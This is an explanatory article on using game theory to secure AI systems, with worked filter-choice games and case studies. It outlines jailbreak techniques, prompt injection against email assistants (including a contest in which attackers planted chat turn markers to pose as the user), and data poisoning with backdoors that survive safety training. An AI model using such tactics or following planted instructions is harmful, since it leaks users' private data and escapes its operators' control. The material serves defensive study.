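# Using game theory to secure AI systems: attacker-defender models and what they guarantee

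## Attackers, defenders and the basic ideas of game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study firms that compete on price or output, and police forces have used it to decide where to send patrols. In the security of artificial intelligence (AI), the two players are an attacker, who tries to make an AI system fail, and a defender, who builds, trains or guards it. Each expects the other to adjust. The analysis tries to set a limit on how often a defence will fail, however the attacker chooses among a stated set of attacks. The usefulness of that limit depends on which attacks are in the set and how well they are measured.

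### Trustworthiness and security

The usual reference for what "trustworthy" means is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which lists seven characteristics. It is a chapter of the voluntary risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and is now revising. A trustworthy system is accurate and dependable, safe, and "secure and resilient", meaning it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps. Its makers are accountable for it and open about it, and people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly because its makers keep harmful bias in check. These qualities can conflict, and NIST considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. Attacker-defender models bear mainly on "secure and resilient", and on privacy where the attacker is after data, but are of little use for the other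 characteristics.

Security and reliability need different tests. NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". An engineer can therefore estimate reliability by drawing test cases from the expected conditions and counting the failures. Suppose a filter misjudges one message in ten thousand. For ordinary users that is a small nuisance, but an attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly, and the failure rate that matters to the defender is then close to 100%. The attacker chooses the conditions, and will choose new ones once the defender has repaired the fault.

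Research on defences has followed the same pattern. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks and defences, describes how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences by designing attacks around each one. Real attackers often need much less skill. In one case from the taxonomy, researchers looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had manipulated, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

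Safety is different from security. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025), a position paper from an author at a security company, defines safety as making a system work as intended without inadvertent harm. It argues that security has to come first, because crafted inputs can steer even a carefully aligned system. The distinction is useful even if one doubts that ranking, because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards.

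### The main attacks

Some attacks take place during training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds to or alters the data a model learns from. Developers of large models collect much of this data from the internet, and a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Data poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself and may, for instance, offer it ready-trained for others to build on. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have found backdoors in such models that survive further training by the new owner, and others that survive additional safety training.

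In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input to a finished model so that the model makes a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and a person often would not notice the change. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to recover its training data or to learn whether a certain record was in it. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to learn about the model's design and parameters, often to prepare for a stronger attack. Availability attacks slow a system down or make it unusable for other people.

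Language models made further attacks possible, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, for example through role play, an unusual encoding or translation into a less common language. Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The victim is often the user, since the model may forward their private messages to a stranger. The danger is greater with agents, which are systems that call a language model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, because planted text can cause an agent to run code or steal files. NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition on 9 November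 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft centres on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them.

Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that exist for parts of cryptography. People use most defences because they appear to work. A defender therefore usually has several defences, each weak against some attack, and has to decide how to use them.

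### Two filters and two attacks

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and has two filters for incoming prompts, but can run only one on each prompt. Attackers have two techniques, A and B. The table gives invented attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that get through.

| Defender's choice | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Filter 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
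| Filter 1 with probability 3/8, otherwise filter 2 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A strategy is a complete plan of play. In this game the defender's simplest strategies are the two filters, and the attacker's are the two attacks. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The attacker's payoff is the success rate, and the defender's is the negative of that rate. A game like this, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, is called a zero-sum game.

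A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response to filter 1 is attack B, and its best response to filter 2 is attack A. If the company must choose one filter permanently, it should choose filter 2 and concede 50%. If it instead keeps switching as attackers adapt, the two sides never settle. Attackers respond to filter 2 with attack A, the company switches to filter 1, attackers switch to attack B, and the company returns to filter 2.

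The company does better by choosing at random for each prompt. A plan that chooses among strategies with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability of using filter 1. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

- attack A: 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p
- attack B: 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

Raising p lowers the rate for A and raises the rate for B by the same amount, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal. That happens at p = 3/8, where both are 35%. The company has cut its worst case from 50% to 35% without improving either filter.

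The 35% figure covers only attacks A and B. An attack C that got past filter 1 in 70% of attempts and filter 2 in 40% would succeed against the 3/8 mixture just over 51% of the time, which is worse than the figure the company started with. The 35% was calculated correctly, but from a table that left out attack C. The defender can add C to the table and solve the larger game, but only after somebody has found it. Vassilev and colleagues say that a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and they want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They also warn that current tests may miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck than the testers could exploit.

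A defender should therefore expect to revise the table for as long as the system runs. NIST makes a similar recommendation on different grounds. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

A second condition is that the company must hide which filter it has drawn each time. It can publish its odds, since the 35% figure was calculated on the assumption that attackers know them. But an attacker who learns which filter is running before choosing an attack will use B against filter 1 and A against filter 2, and will succeed about 54% of the time (3/8 × 60% + 5/8 × 50%). Against such an attacker, the company would do better to run filter 2 permanently.

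### Equilibrium, value and the minimax theorem

Attackers can do the same calculation. If they use A and B equally often, filter 1 lets through the average of 10% and 60%, which is 35%, and filter 2 lets through the average of 50% and 20%, which is also 35%. The company then cannot push the rate below 35%, and attackers cannot push it above 35% while the company keeps to its mixture. A pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own is called a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. The 35% is the value of the game, which is the result each player can guarantee whatever the other does.

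At equilibrium, while attackers split evenly between A and B, the company would lose nothing by dropping its mixture and running filter 1 all the time. It should still keep to 3/8, because attackers could take advantage of even a modest departure. If it ran each filter half the time, attack A would succeed 30% of the time and attack B 40%, so a well-informed attacker would switch to B and gain five percentage points over the value of the game. Those five points are the even mixture's exploitability, which is how much an opponent who plays a best response gains beyond the value of the game.

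That the two calculations meet at the same number is a theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Without randomising they do not meet. A company that must announce a single filter first can hold attackers to 50%. Attackers who must announce a single attack first can be sure of only 20%, because the company would answer A with filter 1 and B with filter 2. Between 20% and 50% the outcome depends on who guesses better. Write M for the table of success rates, x for the defender's probabilities over filters and y for the attacker's probabilities over attacks, so that xᵀMy is the average success rate. The minimax theorem is then the equation

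min over x (max over y xᵀMy) = max over y (min over x xᵀMy)

On the left, the defender chooses probabilities first and the attacker responds; on the right, the attacker goes first. When both players can use mixed strategies, the expected result is the same in either case, so the order of moves doesn't matter. This minimax theorem holds for any two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies, including one with fifty filters and a thousand attacks.

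### Moving first

In practice, the defender usually moves first. A company releases a model with its safeguards, and attackers then have time to study it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where one firm sets its output and a rival follows. In the filter game, the minimax theorem implies that the company's expected result from committing to the 3/8 mixture is the same as when both sides choose at the same time.

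Committing openly to a plan can help the defender when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose the success rates stay the same, but attackers value a success with B twice as much as one with A, while the company considers both equally harmful. If neither side sees the other's plan, the company uses filter 1 one time in twelve at equilibrium, attackers split evenly between A and B, and 35% of attempts get through. If the company instead commits openly to using filter 1 one time in ten, attack A would succeed 46% of the time and attack B 24%. Because attackers value B twice as much, they slightly prefer it at these rates, so they choose B and 24% of attempts get through instead of 35%.

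This improvement depends on knowing what attackers want. If the company has misjudged them and they value the two attacks equally, they will choose A and succeed 46% of the time. With the 3/8 mixture, the 35% success rate holds for attacks A and B whatever the attacker's motives are. A defender who knows little about the attackers may reasonably prefer that mixture, even though 35% is the higher figure.

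### A short history

Von Neumann had parlour games in mind, and decades passed before anyone applied the theory to machine learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game, which they called adversarial classification. Altering messages reduces the spammer's payoff, and the filter's designer anticipates the alterations. Other researchers later used Stackelberg games to schedule security patrols. Vassilev and colleagues trace the modern wave of work on evasion to 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues responded with adversarial training, which adds such examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed it into a minimax problem in which an inner attacker looks for the most damaging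 permitted change and an outer defender adjusts the model against it. With language models, the attacker can also be a model. In automated red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, one model writes jailbreaks, a second responds to them and a third, the judge model, scores the responses. In self-play, attacker and defender both learn from the exchange.

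## Writing a security question about an AI system as a game

A real defender doesn't start with a completed table like the one in the two-filter game, and has to decide what the rows and columns are. This requires settling seven things: what counts as failure, who the players are, what the attacker can change, know and spend, who moves first, what each side sees, what each outcome is worth, and when play ends. It helps to settle them in that order, since the defender can't assign a value to an outcome before defining which outcomes exist.

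The example here is an assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages for them. The attacker plants instructions in an email to the user. Microsoft has issued a public vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711, for an attack of this kind. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant. The contest's rules come close to a full description of a game.

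### The failure and the players

The asset is the user's private mail and the power to send messages in the user's name. The failure has to be something a program or a person can check, and "the assistant gets manipulated" is too vague. In the contest, an attack succeeded if the assistant fetched the attacker's email, the defences did not flag it, and the assistant then called its sending tool with the recipient and text the attacker wanted. At the hardest level, the text had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

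A definition this narrow makes scoring easy, but it doesn't count it as a failure when the assistant gives its user a false summary of the mail and sends nothing. The threat model in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which also concerns an email assistant, includes attempts to extract the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and to divert the assistant from its task. A defender who cares about those attacks needs a separate check for each.

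The attacker is whoever writes the planted email, and the defender is the company that builds and runs the assistant. The user is not a player, because the user does not choose requests in response to either side's plans. People who send ordinary mail are not players either, although their mail will matter once false alarms count against the defender. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of how to stack several defences on one agent, treats the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and outside content, including tool results, as untrusted. If the attacker might be the user, or an employee who can edit the system prompt, this division is wrong and the defender needs a different game.

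Attackers also differ. In a Bayesian game, the attacker's type is drawn at random, and the defender knows or guesses the probability of each type but can't see which one was drawn. One type can represent the absence of an attacker. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) includes this type because responding when there is no attacker lowers the defender's payoff.

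Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company can tune its filter in two ways. Under setting 1, a mass mailer succeeds 1% of the time and a targeted attacker, who has researched the company, succeeds 30% of the time. Under setting 2, the figures are 4% and 10%. A defender who plans for a single worst-case attacker picks setting 2, but one who believes that mass mailers send 95% of the attacks picks setting 1, which lets through 2.45% of attacks on average against 4.3%. Setting 2 has the lower average once targeted attackers account for more than about 13% of attacks. Modeling several types of attacker is therefore worthwhile if the defender has evidence about the mix, such as incident records. Without such evidence, the probabilities are guesses, and planning for a single worst-case attacker is easier to justify.

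### What the attacker can change, know and spend

The sender controls the subject line and body of an email but has no access to the model, the system prompt or the user's request. This is enough for an attack because email assistants routinely fetch untrusted messages before the model reasons or uses a tool, as *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes. The sender's moves include choosing the subject line, which some contest teams used to make the assistant's search more likely to fetch their email. Others hid their instructions there and kept the body ordinary.

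Attackers may have only partial knowledge of a system. The contest organisers, for example, told participants how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around untrusted text and the names of the tools. What attackers know also affects which attacks they can attempt. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), attackers with access to a model's internals can search for a string that makes refusal unlikely, though the string doesn't resemble anything a user would write. Attackers without that access can have a second language model write a message, read the reply and revise it.

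The game should also specify the attacker's budget, because a success rate per attempt means little without it. If one email in a thousand gets through, a sender who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries against the defended web-browsing agent. The email contest did not penalize failed attempts. A company that blocks senders after a few suspicious emails faces an easier game, provided that getting a new address takes the attacker some money or effort.

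### Who moves first

In the email case, the defender moves first, because the move that matters is the choice of a strategy and the company chose its filter before the planted email arrived. The attacker, who may have studied the filter, moves second, even though the filter inspects the email only after it arrives. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) use the same order for spending in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, where the defender commits to a budget for finding and repairing flaws and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

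Simultaneous moves suit cases where neither side can see the other's current choice. Galinkin and colleagues use them to model an intrusion into a computer network, where the attacker and defender each pick an action at every time step. Having the attacker move first can suit data poisoning, since the attacker tampers with the data before the developer decides what to inspect.

The defender can sometimes change the order of moves. idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a notice about research at the German centre CISPA, describes a proposal by Christoph Landolt and his co-authors to release new AI models in stages, so that software vendors get a head start over criminals. Landolt cites an estimate that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and an attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

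A defender in doubt should let the attacker move second. Write L(x, y) for the defender's expected loss when the defender plays x and the attacker plays y. Whatever y the attacker really uses,

L(x, y) ≤ max over y′ of L(x, y′)

The right-hand side is the defender's loss when the attacker has studied x and picked the most damaging reply. A plan that keeps this loss low does at least as well against attackers who moved earlier, moved at the same time or knew less. A company that wrongly assumes it will see the attack first has no such guarantee. In the two-filter game, it would expect to lose 20% but could lose 50% or more. The inequality covers only attacks on the list. In a game that is not zero-sum, the defender has to assume the reply that hurts the defender most, which may not be the one the attacker prefers. Tests should also let the attacker respond to the defence. *The Attacker Moves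 Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only against fixed attacks should not be regarded as robust.

This caution can make a defender perform worse. Galinkin and colleagues trained defenders on a simulated network of 50 computers. They trained pessimistic defenders against attackers who saw everything the defender saw, and optimistic ones against attackers who saw only the machines they controlled and the neighbouring ones. The optimistic defenders did better on average when tested against both kinds of attacker. The pessimistic defenders spent 42% of their actions on restoring machines, the most burdensome response, compared with 33% for the optimistic ones. This does not contradict the inequality, because the pessimistic defenders never found the minimax strategy. Their training settled on a plan that limited losses, without finding one that would drive the attacker out. Some of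 their disadvantage therefore comes from the learning method and would shrink with a better one.

### What each side sees

Contest participants could not read the assistant's answers, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed. A real sender would rarely learn as much, although they would know an attack had succeeded when the message arrived. The adaptive attackers in *DefenseComposer* can learn whether a filter caught the text, whether the agent carried on with its task and which tools it called. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants text in an agent's tool results and sees the agent's public actions, but not its private instructions or reasoning. GPT-Red, another trained attacker discussed in that paper, refines its text by querying the defender.

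The defender sees alerts and logs, and cannot tell a day without attacks from a day when attacks went undetected. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, model an intrusion into a company's servers in which the defender sees only alerts and the attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions. They give three reasons for assuming such a well-informed attacker: insiders may see that much, nobody generally knows what an attacker can see, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve. The third reason is a computational convenience, so it isn't evidence about the threat.

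### What each outcome is worth

The simplest payoffs are zero-sum, as in the two-filter game, so the defender does not have to guess what attackers want. But the defender also wants the assistant to work, and if the payoff counts only successful attacks, the defender's best strategy is to block every email.

Zhang and colleagues use payoffs that also reward finishing the user's task:

| How the run ends | Defender | Attacker |
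|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task finished | 1 | 0.05 |
| Attack fails, task not finished | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Attack succeeds | −1 | 1 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 only for properly formatted attempts. The two columns do not sum to a constant, so this is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. General-sum payoffs represent what people want more closely, but they are harder to get right because the defender must also estimate the attacker's interests. In Dritsoula (2017), for example, the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being detected.

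In the spam game of Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, disguise has a price. The spammer earns 20 for each message that gets through and, in the simplest version, pays 1 for each word added to disguise it, so no disguise is worth more than about 20 words. The filter's operator earns 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The filter adds up evidence word by word, and the spammer looks for the cheapest additions that bring the total below the threshold. The operator then works backwards. If A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, the probability of receiving x′ from a spammer is

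P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′

On a collection with 481 spam messages and a false-alarm penalty of 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before they were disguised and all 481 after. The filter that allowed for disguises missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

This recovery was possible partly because the defender moved last. The spammer responded to the ordinary filter without expecting the operator to respond in turn. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that nobody had tampered with the training data. When they let play continue, the version in which spammers add words never reached a stable state. The filter learned to associate the added words with spam, so spammers stopped using them, and the filter then came to treat them as innocent again.

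Blocking a real message is much worse than letting an advertisement through a spam filter, but for the email assistant a leaked forecast is worse than a blocked email. False alarms still matter for the assistant, because they can greatly outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose that one request in 10,000 carries an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In 10,000 requests it catches 0.95 attacks on average and raises 99.99 false alarms, or about 105 false alarms for each attack caught, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The same filter would look much better on a test set made up half of attacks, because about 99 in every 100 alarms would be real.

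The defender can include this in the payoffs. Let c be the harm from a false alarm and H the harm from a successful attack. Compared with having no filter, the filter reduces total harm if 0.95 × H is more than 99.99 × c, so an attack has to do about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. A leaked forecast may well do that much harm, but an email that gets the assistant to send the word "confirmation" to a stranger may not. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their detectors to false-alarm rates below 5%. At 5%, with the other figures unchanged, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each attack caught. Attackers also partly determine the base rate. If a filter discourages them, attacks become rarer and a larger share of its alarms is false.

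### When play ends

In Zhang and colleagues' game, play ends when the agent stops or runs out of turns. The attacker can use each planting site once, and neither side remembers anything from one run to the next. A single round is easier to analyse and fits an attacker who gets one try. If attackers can learn from failures, the game needs several rounds.

The email contest involved repetition on two scales. Participants revised their emails within each phase, and between phases the organisers strengthened the defences, partly by blocking first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. The contest closed on a fixed date, but a deployed assistant has no set end date, so its defender has to choose a horizon, such as the next filter update, and limit any security claims to that period.

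### When the defender has the wrong game

When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its real purpose was destruction, so the defenders had the attacker's payoffs wrong. Hammar and colleagues cite the mistake, which delayed effective responses, as an example of a misspecified model.

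More data does not always correct such an error. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out where players end up if they learn from experience but never consider the truth as a possibility. Each player has a set of candidate models, labelled θ, and each model gives a probability Qθ(y | x) for outcome y after action x. The true probabilities Q(y | x) may not be in the set. If the player takes action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of model θ (leaving out private signals) is

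K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ln(Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x))]

The sum is over actions, and the average E is over true outcomes. The misfit is zero if the model correctly predicts the results of every action the player takes, and positive otherwise. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs, which include only the models with the smallest misfit. Nash equilibrium instead requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions on the candidate models, every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium.

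Their first example has a single player, a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. Charging 2 earns more on average, 68 against 20. But the monopolist considers only demand lines flatter than the true one. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist tries it. If the monopolist always charges 10, the best-fitting line makes 2 look better again. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36 and believes that both prices earn the same on average.

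A company has a similar problem if its candidate models of the attacker include only crude mass mailings. It can fit those models to its logs every month and tune its filter to the best one, but that model will still be wrong. If the best model still fits the logs poorly, the company needs other kinds of model, because more logs will not help.

The misfit can also be zero when the belief is wrong. Because K weights each action by how often the player takes it, it doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the player never takes. Suppose the company never inspects email that its filter has passed. Nothing in its data contradicts the belief that an inspection would find nothing, and that belief makes inspecting seem a waste of money, so the company continues not to inspect. Checking a small random sample of passed email would give it data to test the belief.

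Hammar and colleagues apply the idea to their server game. Their defender starts with a guess about the game, updates it from alerts using Bayes' rule, and plans a few steps ahead as if the guess were true. They prove that once the game stops changing, the guesses concentrate on the best fits available, and that if play settles, it reaches a variant of Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the best available fit is accurate.

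### Signs of a badly written game

Playing the game, by hand or in simulation, and looking at how the attacker wins reveals some mistakes in its design. Suppose a defender took the payoffs of Zhang and colleagues and made them zero-sum by giving the attacker the negative of the defender's score. The attacker would then score 0.2 whenever the agent failed to finish its task, and could do so by sending an email of confusing gibberish that leaks nothing. If the defender worries about sabotage, it should be listed as a separate failure with its own penalty. If not, these payoffs reward the attacker for something the defender doesn't care about, and the defender will prepare for the wrong attack. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving the attacker the same score for every properly formatted failed attack, whether or not the agent finished its task.

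An attacker may also win with powers that no real attacker has. If a planted email works only because its author could read the assistant's private reasoning or rewrite the user's request, we learn little about what strangers who can only send email could do. The defender can remove the doubtful power and play again. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* includes such a test, in which the attacker cannot query the target and must reuse pages prepared against another agent.

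An attack missing from the model is harder to notice, because the solved game looks safe without it. Top-ranked contest teams often inserted the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, so that part of the email looked like a new request from the user. A game that listed only persuasive sentences as attacks would have missed this. The organisers stripped such markers from the input in the second phase. The clearest sign of a missing attack is an incident that matches no strategy in the game.

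Even a complete list of moves can become incomplete when a system gains new capabilities. Majumdar and Chavan consider N possible attacks, each with at least a chance ε of being discovered in every round until the defender repairs it. If repairs work and last, the probability that any attack remains open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains. If the list keeps growing, because the assistant accepts longer messages or gains new tools, the defender still repairs each attack eventually, but at least one may always be open. A company that lets its email assistant open attachments should therefore review the list of moves before relying on the old result.

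## Measuring the payoffs and solving the game

Researchers usually measure the payoffs in an attacker-defender game by running every known attack against every available defence and recording how often each attack works. They then treat the resulting table as the game, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Game of Phones* (2026) applies this method to simulated calls between language models playing telephone scammers and models playing targets who try to waste the scammers' time. The results of the calls fill the table, and solving the game gives a benchmark for judging how well the models play.

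Each entry also depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget. The attack success rate for the same attacker and defender is therefore 13% or 34%, depending on the budget. A company comparing two filters has to give attackers the same budget against both.

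### The linear program

With two filters, a little algebra finds the best mixture. Larger tables need a linear program, which is a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Let M_ij be the measured success rate of attack j against filter i, let x_i be the probability of using filter i, and let v be the worst-case success rate. The defender's program is

minimise v

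subject to Σ_i x_i M_ij ≤ v for every attack j,

Σ_i x_i = 1, and x_i ≥ 0 for every filter i

Each attack has one inequality, which keeps its average success rate at or below v. In the two-filter game the inequalities are 10x₁ + 50x₂ ≤ v and 60x₁ + 20x₂ ≤ v, and the smallest possible v is 35, at x₁ = 3/8. A mirror-image program gives the attacker's mixture and, by the minimax theorem, the same v. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) applies the defender's program to a network-security game, maximising payoffs instead of minimising losses, and solves it separately for each state of the network.

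Standard software quickly solves programs with thousands of rows and columns. Filling in the payoff table usually takes far longer, and nobody can list every prompt an attacker might write.

### Adding attacks and filters one at a time

In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a method that starts from a small table and adds to it only when necessary. They called it the double oracle algorithm. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response to a given mixture, and each player has one. A round has three steps:

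1. Solve the current table for both players' mixtures.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching all strategies and not only those in the table.
3. Add the new strategies and measure their entries. If neither player has found a new one, stop.

Suppose the company with two filters searches for new attacks and finds an attack C that succeeds 40% of the time against filter 1 and 70% against filter 2. (These rates are the reverse of those in the earlier example of an overlooked attack.) Against the 3/8 mixture, C succeeds 3/8 × 40% + 5/8 × 70% = 58.75% of the time. The old solution's exploitability is therefore 23.75 percentage points, the difference between 58.75% and the 35% the company had calculated.

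Adding C puts one more inequality into the linear program, 40x₁ + 70x₂ ≤ v. The best mixture now uses filter 1 with probability 5/7, and B and C each succeed 48.6% of the time. Re-solving recovers about 10 of the 23.75 points lost to C, but the other 13.6 remain lost even with the best mixture of the two filters. Attack A succeeds only 21% of the time, so the attacker no longer has a reason to use it. The company's engineers then build a third filter, against which every attack succeeds 30% of the time.

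| Round | Filters | Attacks | Best mixture | Value | Best new reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | A, B | 3/8, 5/8 | 35% | attack C, 58.75% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | A, B, C | 5/7, 2/7 | 48.6% | filter 3, 30% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | filter 3 only | 30% | none |

The value can rise or fall from one round to the next, so a falling value doesn't mean the method has nearly finished. McMahan and his co-authors instead use an upper and a lower bound on the value of the full game, which is solved when the two meet. The defender can always keep the current mixture, so the full game's value is at most what the attacker's best response achieves against that mixture. By the same reasoning, it is at least what the attacker's current mixture achieves against the defender's best response. In round 1 the upper bound is 58.75%, and the lower bound would be 30% if the defender's oracle had already found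 filter 3.

The method provably ends at an equilibrium if the game is zero-sum and finite and the best responses are exact, because each round before the last adds at least one strategy and a finite game has only finitely many. In the worst case the table ends up containing the whole game, and for some games with many moves the number of rounds grows exponentially. The method often stops much sooner. McMahan and colleagues used it to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. With 328 possible sensor placements, it finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for solving the full linear program.

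### When the best response is a trained model

When a strategy is as complicated as a program that defends a network, nobody can calculate an exact best response. Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted the method to this case in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and called it policy-space response oracles. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what a player has observed, and here it is usually a neural network. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. In every round, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produces a new policy for each player against the opponent's current mixture. Simulations then measure the new policies against the old ones, and a solver finds the next mixtures. According to *PoolFlip* (2025), which applies the method to a game about secretly taking control of a resource, its use in cybersecurity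 is only beginning.

The proof no longer applies when training replaces the exact oracle, as it does in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026). A search that finds nothing better may have been too weak to find a better strategy that exists. Missing an attack is more serious than missing a filter. If the company's search had missed C, the company would have reported a worst case of 35% while a real attacker could reach 58.75%. If its engineers had missed filter 3, the 48.6% guarantee would still have been true for attacks A, B and C, and the company would only have lost the chance to improve on it. A defender with limited computing time should therefore spend more of it searching for attacks than for defences before quoting a worst case. Even then, a trained attacker gives only a lower estimate of the true exploitability.

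Time limits add another gap. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), a study of conservation patrols, stops its search after a fixed number of rounds and describes this as common practice. The last mixture is then only the best reply to what the search had found by then.

### A backdoor game on handwritten digits

*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) measures the payoffs of a game about backdoors in image classifiers and solves it. The classifier reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The attacker overlays a faint wave or ramp pattern on training images of the digit 3 without changing their labels, and later adds the pattern to other digits so that the classifier reads them as 3s. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images.

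The game has three versions. In the smallest, the attacker chooses the pattern's strength in training and again in use, and the defender chooses how strongly to subtract. Each strength takes one of 14 values, so the attacker has 196 strategies, the defender has 14 and the table has 2,744 entries. The second version also lets the attacker choose what share of the 3s to poison, and the third lets the defender choose what share of inputs to clean. The researchers trained a network for each entry and solved the tables by linear programming. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate after cleaning, or zero if accuracy after cleaning is 90% or less, because the defender would then reject the model. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

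Some equilibria are mixed. In the smallest game with the wave pattern and half of the 3s poisoned, the attacker uses very faint patterns (strengths of 0.02 and 0.01) 91% of the time and much stronger ones otherwise. The defender subtracts weakly, at 0.05, 72% of the time and at full strength, 0.5, in most of the rest. The game's value is 0.105, though the tables give it a minus sign, which the payoff formula cannot produce for the attacker. Kallas and colleagues conclude that neither side should always use its full power, since a strong pattern works better but is easier to estimate and remove. That trade-off is partly an assumption, because they used a formula in which the estimate improves with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the pattern, and did not run a method for recovering the pattern.

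Other equilibria show a flaw in the payoffs. With 5% of the 3s poisoned, the defender subtracts at full strength and accuracy falls to 81%. The payoff is then zero, the defender's best possible score. The 90% threshold was meant to penalize a clumsy attacker, but a defender can also push accuracy below it by ruining its own classifier, much as an email filter can stop every attack by blocking all mail.

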